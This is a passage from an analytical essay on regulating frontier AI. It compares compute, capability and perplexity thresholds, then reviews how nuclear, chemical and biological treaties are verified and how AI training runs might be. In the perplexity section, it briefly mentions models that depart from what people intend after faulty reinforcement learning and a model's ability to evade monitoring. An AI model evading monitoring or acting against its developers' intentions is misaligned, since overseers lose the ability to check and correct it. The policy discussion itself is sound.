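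Nelson proposes repairing the system "from the bottom up" rather than replacing it. Nelson would have states keep the existing controls, update the lists faster, involve industry continuously and have the different regimes warn each other about new technologies. States should also start from threats rather than from particular technologies. This last suggestion is the most useful for AI because it moves towards the general purpose criterion. Faster updating would help with a new kind of 3D printer, which has to be shipped, but would do much less about a file that has already left the country.

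Existing control lists barely cover general-purpose AI. The Centre for Future Generations found in 2024 that several regimes controlled software for developing weapons, which might indirectly cover some AI models, but none gave explicit specifications for advanced models. The Wassenaar and European Union rules also exempt software that is generally available to the public. Under a literal reading, a developer could exempt a model from these controls by letting everyone download it.

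### Counting compute

Lawmakers who want a number have mostly chosen training compute. For a standard language model, a good estimate is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* counts just those.)

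Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce the risks. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This model would be above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

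Now suppose that better data and methods make training three times as efficient. A developer could then build an equally capable model with the same number of parameters and about 6.7 trillion tokens, using 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model would be just as dangerous but would fall below both thresholds.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or threefold roughly every 21 months. Their largest models used about a millionth of the EU's compute threshold, so the rate at the frontier could be quite different.

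Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had supported the Californian threshold, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

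The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes training after pretraining, and worries that computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. Even with that qualification, a threshold of 10²⁶ now excludes models it was meant to cover.

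The formula also leaves out a growing part of the work. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. Generating an attempt takes about 2 × *N* operations per token, and learning from it takes another 6 × *N*. If the efficient model above generated and learned from five trillion tokens of attempts, that would add 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

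| FLOP | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | none | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficient model | 8 × 10²⁴ | none | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Efficient model, trained further | 8 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

The further training puts the model back above the EU's threshold only if regulators count it. European and Californian law both count later training, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A treaty would have to settle many such details, including how to treat discarded training runs and small models trained on a larger model's outputs.

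Run-time compute is even harder to include. The example model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token. Using a million tokens on one hard problem, instead of a thousand, raises the compute to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about a twenty-millionth of the efficient model's pretraining compute, and no training threshold would count it, yet it may determine whether the model solves the problem.

Despite these faults, compute has an advantage over most alternatives because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins. A regulator can therefore question them before the model exists, though a foreign inspector might not be able to confirm their answers.

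### Testing what a model can do

A more direct approach is to set the threshold at the dangerous ability itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test for biological weapons risk. Novices simulate the key steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model improves their success rate. Some developers also publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training build and use biological weapons.

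A capability threshold doesn't become outdated when training becomes cheaper. It would cover a small model with a dangerous skill and exempt a large, harmless one. But testers can only report the capabilities they find, and someone with more time or better tools may find more. The weights must also exist before anyone can test them, and they could be stolen in the meantime.

Even a numerical capability threshold leaves room for disagreement. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing in late 2026, the company stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded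 that the company had already crossed it, based on the same policy and a public report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that report or see the unredacted version. The disagreement is partly over how fast capabilities would have advanced without AI, which nobody can observe. Two rival governments would have much stronger reasons to interpret such a threshold in their own favour.

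### Asking what the model is for

The general purpose criterion already applies to some uses of AI. A government that used a model to design a nerve agent for its army would break the CWC, whatever software it used, and the BWC's ban on developing weapons is equally broad. This coverage needs no new treaty and will not go out of date as software changes.

The criterion works less well for the model itself, because it relies on types and quantities as evidence of intent. Holding far more nerve agent than a state's researchers could use is suspicious. Quantity is weaker evidence for a frontier model, which has thousands of legitimate purposes and can serve as many users from one copy as there are chips to run it. Type is slightly more informative. A model trained on pathogen data and stripped of its safeguards looks more suspicious than a general assistant, though a vaccine company might want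 the same thing.

A rule based on intent would also fail to cover accidents. Some people who want limits on frontier AI fear that developers will lose control of a system they built with good intentions.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure, the model's general ability to predict text. During pretraining a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To calculate its loss, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over text that was not in the training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values of both indicate better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

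OpenAI's chief scientist makes the case for it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from this one simple process. He proposes common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. He also published OpenAI's own results, which fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. (These must be logarithms, since perplexity cannot be lower than 1.)

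One clear advantage of limiting loss instead of compute is that models that predict text equally well fall on the same side of the limit, even if one took less compute to train. The threefold gain in the earlier example took the model below the EU's compute threshold, but it would not have changed the model's loss if the model predicted text equally well. A METR employee makes this point in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a collection of reactions.

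OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), their post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it ignores reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to 149, so a limit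 on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A cap on pretraining alone would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants at least as much attention given to monitoring and to AI's share of the development work.

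Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this applied to the leading companies, a cap could at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

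*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the clearest example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would pass any limit while remaining very capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods under the cap, and that capabilities could then jump if the cap were lifted or someone stole the methods. They still favour a cap, ideally one that also restrains research into algorithms, because a flawed standard could be improved later and the delay would be useful in itself.

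The data behind the proposal are also open to interpretation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Limits are urgent if the faster decline reflects AI speeding up its own development.

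gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the accumulated improvements in one model. OpenAI's president described the model the same way. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, which fits this account. The break is also missing from two broader capability indices. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that differences in how well models use several output tokens might explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fall in loss is real, but its cause is unsettled because so few models are on the steeper line.

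Perplexity seems better suited to one company pacing its own models than to a treaty. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare, though measuring loss per character on a shared test set would remove much of that difficulty. Gaming is the greater obstacle, because to check for it, rival governments would have to let each other's auditors read the training code and data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

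### How fast a threshold would have to move

The uranium definition has barely needed changing in half a century, but a compute threshold would have to fall continually to keep catching the same level of capability. At the rate implied by Patel and Han's experiments, efficiency would improve about 2.8-fold between the first proposal to add the Novichoks to the CWC and their addition. If a treaty revised its compute threshold that slowly, the threshold would always be out of date.

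The EU can change its threshold more quickly, because the AI Act lets the European Commission do so without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities justify that. States might not give an international body the same power over their own companies, but they could instead write annual reductions in the threshold into the treaty, to take effect unless members voted to stop them.

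Lowering the threshold to keep covering the same capability would bring more and more laboratories under the treaty, most of them doing nothing dangerous. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP and fell by a factor of three every 21 months would be about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP after seven years, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. A university with 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much computing in about twelve days.

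## Checking compliance in nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

A clear definition is of little use if nobody can check whether states are following the rule. The nuclear and chemical treaties have inspectors, who work quite differently under each treaty, but the biological treaty has none.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) distinguishes IAEA safeguards from arms control verification, which writers on AI often conflate. Safeguards check activity within a single state, whereas in arms control verification, states agree on a procedure for judging whether each is keeping to its limits. Nonproliferation treaties mostly need checks within individual states, though rivals checking each other's arsenals have run into many of the same difficulties.

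### How nuclear safeguards work

The checks begin when a state declares all the nuclear material it holds and sends the IAEA the design of each plant that will handle any. The agency then divides each plant into areas, with fixed points where material enters and leaves. The operator measures the material that passes those points, and the government reports the changes to the agency each month.

About once a year, the operator stops work to take inventory. Inspectors compare the operator's list with what is on the shelves, then test randomly chosen containers. They weigh the containers, hold gamma-ray or neutron detectors against them, and send small samples from them to the agency's laboratory outside Vienna.

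They don't have to test everything. Suppose a store holds 200 canisters with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty at least four of them to get 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium. If inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing all four, the number of canisters they need to test is roughly:

200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) ≈ 88

A state could instead take a little from every canister, so inspectors also measure part of their sample much more precisely.

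Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. After measuring a canister, an inspector closes it with a numbered seal, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody has to measure that canister again. Cameras record places such as the ponds where power stations keep spent fuel. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, inspectors have to measure again, but this doesn't prove cheating, since workers sometimes knock seals off by accident.

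How often they come depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. The agency sets a timeliness goal, the longest it wants a diversion to go unnoticed:

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still inside spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
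| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The agency estimates that a state with plutonium metal would need only seven to ten days to make bomb components from it. Inspectors who check monthly might therefore not discover the loss until after the components were ready. The monthly goal is a compromise between early warning and the number of inspectors that states will pay for and accept.

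### The material balance

The central calculation in safeguards is simple bookkeeping. For each area and period, inspectors work out how much material is unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 340 kg has 10 kg unaccounted for. That is more than a significant quantity, but it can happen without anyone taking plutonium, because some sticks to pipes or ends up in waste, and every measurement has a small error.

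The hardest plants to check are those that separate plutonium from spent fuel, because the plutonium flows through them dissolved in acid and inspectors cannot count it as separate items. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to handle about this much, and the IAEA expects measurements at reprocessing plants to be accurate to roughly 1%.

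If the 80 kg is a standard deviation, a plant where nothing was diverted would show a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about one year in three. Inspectors therefore can't raise the alarm at every 80 kg gap. To raise a false alarm at such a plant no more than 5% of the time, they would have to set the threshold at about 132 kg. A diversion would then have to reach about 263 kg to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, which is enough for more than 30 bombs by the agency's measure.

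Gaps of this kind have occurred at real plants. In 2003 Japan announced that a much smaller plant, at Tokai, had yielded about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than its records indicated, roughly 3% of the total. Officials blamed waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates, and later reduced the figure to 59 kg.

One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. The plant in the example handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is less than 7 kg, and inspectors would probably notice if 22 kg suddenly disappeared. This works less well if a state diverts material gradually. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, but a scale that reads 1% low does so every month, and the state could hide its diversion within that error.

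At large plants, the agency therefore relies on much more than accounting records. Inspectors check during construction that the pipes match the drawings. Instruments track the level and density of liquid in the tanks, detectors monitor the routes by which plutonium could leave, and inspectors may be present around the clock. Together these measures make diversion from a declared plant difficult and risky, but the confidence they give cannot be expressed as a single number and rests partly on judgement.

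### Iraq's undeclared programme

All these methods apply to plants that a state has declared. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors new powers, and they uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium using magnets and centrifuges. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never entered.

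American intelligence had missed much of it too. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), even after the war Iraq concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

Safeguards had tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where Iraq said it was, but had hardly tested whether the declaration was complete. Better scales and more cameras at the declared sites would not have helped, because the enrichment machines were elsewhere. The agency already had the legal power to request special inspections of other places, but it needed grounds to do so, and its routine work didn't provide any.

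### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state signs on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. It requires the state to also declare uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment, and activities that may involve no nuclear material, such as enrichment research or making centrifuge parts. A state hiding an enrichment plant therefore also has to hide the workshop that supplies it.

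The protocol also lets inspectors visit places outside the ordinary safeguards system, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can wipe surfaces with cotton swabs to look for microscopic particles of uranium, whose composition shows how enriched the uranium is. Removing every particle from a building is very hard.

Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) trace how safeguards developed from the pre-1991 system into "integrated" safeguards and then into the State-level concept. Under the State-level concept, analysts consider the country as a whole. They list the routes by which it could plausibly get material for a bomb, work out what each step would look like from outside, and send inspectors where checks would be most informative. Russia objected in the early 2010s that this left too much room for subjective judgement and for intelligence supplied by rival governments.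 The objection is partly fair, but if the agency treated every state identically, it would again spend most of its effort where there was the most declared material, as it did before the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long declined to do so. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 but stopped in 2021. Inspectors may visit sites only for purposes set out in the protocol, and the host may restrict what they see to protect commercial or security secrets. Work on detonators and warhead designs, which needs no uranium, remains especially hard to find.

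The agency's annual conclusions reflect these differences in access. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament initiative, in one year in the early 2020s the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether another 60 had undeclared material. For 45 countries with no protocol in force, it could confirm only that their declared material was in peaceful use.

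For a few countries the conclusion covers even less, and it does not extend to their weapons. The agency reported for 2024 that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use, and made a similar finding about "selected facilities" in the five nuclear-weapon states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

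### Inspecting the chemical industry

Chemical inspectors have far more plants to cover than nuclear inspectors do, and most of them are privately owned. Governments collect the figures for their declarations from the companies. Besides the plants that handle scheduled chemicals, they declare several thousand that make ordinary organic chemicals, since some of these could switch to making weapons.

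The OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. A plant with chemicals on Schedule 2, which have modest civilian uses, normally gets 48 hours' notice, and plants of less concern get five days. Inspectors check that the equipment and production records match the declaration and look for signs of chemicals that should not be there, especially the nerve and blister agents on Schedule 1. The OPCW chooses many of the plants partly at random, so a company cannot be sure of avoiding inspection.

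Chemical companies would accept inspections only if inspectors did not carry away their trade secrets, and they pressed for limits during the negotiations (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023). The result was managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. Staff may cover a control panel, log off computers or put away documents, but they must make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. The inspectors' chemical analyser can run software that compares a sample with a library of relevant compounds and reports only the matches, so it can identify a nerve agent without revealing the company's new drug or pesticide.

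The treaty also provides for challenge inspections, which are much tougher. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. If the inspection goes ahead, the host can still manage access, and it has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country to let inspectors inside the site's perimeter.

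No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asked for one would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the host had used those four and a half days to hide evidence, the request would embarrass the accuser and make the suspect look innocent. The suspect might also ask for an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter some cheating, though it is hard to tell how much when nobody has ever used it.

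National laws weaken the system further. A 1998 American law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The OPCW also faced the same difficulty in Syria that the IAEA had faced in Iraq. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The OPCW verified their destruction but could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

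### The biological treaty's missing inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and many officials doubted that such weapons were useful in war or that anyone could verify a ban. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its secret programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

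Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. These reports are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that lower the risk of one state misreading another. Only about half of the members send a report in a typical year, and nobody checks what they write.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added an inspectorate to the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2001 the draft ran to about 200 pages. It provided for declarations of biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, visits to randomly selected sites, and investigations when one member accused another. The United States rejected it that July. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the protocol would do little to catch cheats but would put national security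 and confidential business information at risk.

Fixing either fault would have made the other worse, because inspectors with freer access to vaccine factories would have caught more cheats but also learned more secrets. The United States also had its own secrets to consider. Two months later the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, which officials described as defensive research. An inspector who found the device might still not have known whether the treaty allowed it.

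Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group needs consensus, and its December 2025 session ended without the final report it had hoped to adopt (CBW Events, 2025). Two sessions later, in August 2026, it produced only a procedural report (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, at least provisionally.

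This figure overstates how close delegates are to agreement. They can withdraw their approval of any paragraph if the whole document fails, and on the first day several objected in public to wording they had accepted in private. The chair, Brazil's Frederico Meyer, set aside the most divisive subjects, including how far the bodies the report would create should operate by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, and India wanted any arrangement to treat all members equally.

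The draft would set up two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and the other to support international cooperation. It would not create inspectors, and it would refer verification to another open-ended working group for further discussion. By the last day in August, delegates had settled most of the wording on what that group may discuss.

The final session opens on 7 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's notice *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Negotiators often make their last concessions just before a deadline, so a deal is possible. Italy's ambassador, who presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

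### Why states refuse inspectors

A state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by letting inspectors go everywhere. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely do this, given how much money arms races waste. They argue that inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. For example, inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learn how to attack it.

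Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period the cheat's effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. Success is obvious to everyone, and if the effort fails, monitoring still detects it with probability *m*. *G* is what the cheat gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished. *S* is the surplus that the agreement creates, the most that the other side could offer as a reward for complying. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold if:

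[*p* + *m*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat should expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation. Suppose that *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, monitoring must detect at least 39% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20%, perhaps because the state has a large civilian industry, monitoring must detect about 94%.

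Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which inspectors reveal so much that the watching state would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If that limit were 60% in the example, an agreement would be possible with the slower cheat but not with the faster one. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed nothing useful, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

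After 1991, inspections to verify that Iraq had disarmed also risked exposing Saddam Hussein to overthrow. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also guarded Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the latest demand for access would endanger the regime. Washington took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that he still had weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

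This explains the obstruction well but is less convincing for the 2003 war, which Coe and Vaynman think full transparency would have prevented. In their model, the watching state accepts good evidence when it gets it. Iraq let inspectors back in during late 2002 and opened even palaces to them. They found no active weapons programme, but the United States invaded anyway. Perhaps a few months of access could not undo a decade of suspicion, or perhaps Washington wanted more than disarmament.

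In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive checks.

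The outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the superpowers banned the tests they could monitor from a distance and did not ban the rest. The gap between three and seven inspections a year fits less well, because it is hard to believe that four more visits would have exposed Soviet defences to attack if three would not. President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any number of inspections Moscow would accept. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of objection that domestic opponents are powerful only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much. That may be true in general, but domestic politics seem to have had some independent effect in 1963.

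Better inspection techniques can ease the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in America's most secret factories. The 1987 treaty instead let the Americans place a sensor at the exit of one Soviet missile plant, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that this arrangement could miss some cheating but judged it good enough.

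### How the technology affects inspection

Vaynman and Volpe try to predict which technologies will cause this trouble. One of their measures is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. They coded 24 technologies on both measures, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Some of them fit as follows:

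| | Military use easy to recognise | Military use hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of uses | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Wide range of uses | Warships, combat aircraft | Satellites after 1970, hacking tools, biotechnology after 1953 |

Limits on long-range missiles became easier to verify once the missiles could be distinguished from space rockets. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch pads for both, so the United States insisted on inspecting both, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads. American analysts could tell them apart in satellite photographs, and the two countries agreed on limits that did not require inspectors.

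Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but nuclear sites are separate from most other industry, so inspectors who visit them learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but their complaints concerned only the nuclear industry. They also thought inspections would usefully show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

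West Germany and other industrial states obtained limits on what inspectors could see. The standard safeguards agreement of the early 1970s confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. This restriction protected nuclear companies' secrets, and it helps explain how Iraq could enrich uranium a short walk from the buildings inspectors visited.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner of the table a "dead zone", where inspectors would need to see a great deal and would learn too much by doing so. The only arms control agreement they found there is the BWC, and they count its lack of verification as partial support for their theory. They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

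However, their coding gives chemical weapons and modern biotechnology identical scores. Military use is hard to recognise in both cases, armies have few uses for either, and both belong to very large civilian industries. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and group chemical weapons with nuclear technology, where states can agree on intrusive inspections. The scores therefore cannot explain why chemical weapons have an inspectorate and biological weapons do not.

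Physical scale probably explains part of the difference. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and making that much involves storage tanks, deliveries and waste that inspectors can compare with a company's records. A biological laboratory leaves far less evidence, and its staff can sterilise the equipment before inspectors arrive. The chemical treaty also had the support of an industry that helped to design its inspections, while negotiations on the biological protocol reached their last stage just as a sceptical American administration took office. With more support from industry and Washington, biological inspections might have gone ahead in 2001, though they would surely have missed more than chemical inspections do.

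## Checking compliance with limits on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be one of the technologies that rivals can't inspect without learning too much about each other. How much inspectors would have to see depends on what an agreement requires. A useful test case is the modest agreement Daley describes, under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and neither could carry out such a run without monitoring.

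This agreement sets no caps, so both countries could keep building stronger models, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks that could appeal to two governments that fear being surprised and doubt that a short lead would last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

Each country's law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that would show any tampering. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with inventories of chips. If something didn't match, the secretariat could ask for managed access, much as chemical weapons inspectors do. The governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley leaves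 other countries out for simplicity, but a real agreement would need the help of any state that hosts many of the relevant chips.

### Four things to check

Existing laws offer little to build on. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that compute thresholds rely on developers' own reports because nobody has a technical way to verify training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what could replace self-reporting. The working paper, written for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. It divides verification into four checks.

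If China declared a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at one of its data centres, the secretariat would have to confirm that the run took place as described and that the resulting model met any rules about its contents or abilities. It would also have to confirm that the site's other chips were not doing another large run and that China had no undeclared large clusters. Daley's agreement needs little checking of the model itself, since it only requires countries to declare runs and let the secretariat monitor them. The other checks raise the same question that Iraq raised for the IAEA, which is whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

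A state that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught. If the secretariat had a 95% chance of catching an undeclared training run at a known site but a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, deterrence would depend on a chance of detection close to 30%.

### The size of an undeclared run

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer wants to finish a run of that size in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

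10²⁶ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

An H100 might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of its maximum, so the run would need about 32,000 of them. Each would draw 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, for a total of about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

A separate site of that size would be hard to hide, but it would be small next to the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from September, estimates that the largest operating data centre, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The example run would need about a twentieth of that. If the whole site worked on the run at the same efficiency, the run would take four or five days.

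The IAEA's monthly goal for plutonium would therefore be far too slow here. The secretariat would need almost continuous records and a very precise account of computing at big sites. An unexplained 5% of the power at Colossus 2 would be 47 megawatts, enough for the whole run. Plutonium accounting at Rokkasho has the same weakness.

Better chips and algorithms make the task harder. Suppose a newer chip delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 2 kilowatts, and that better methods then cut the compute needed for the same model to a third, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest might happen in about 21 months:

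| | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 32,000 | 45 MW |
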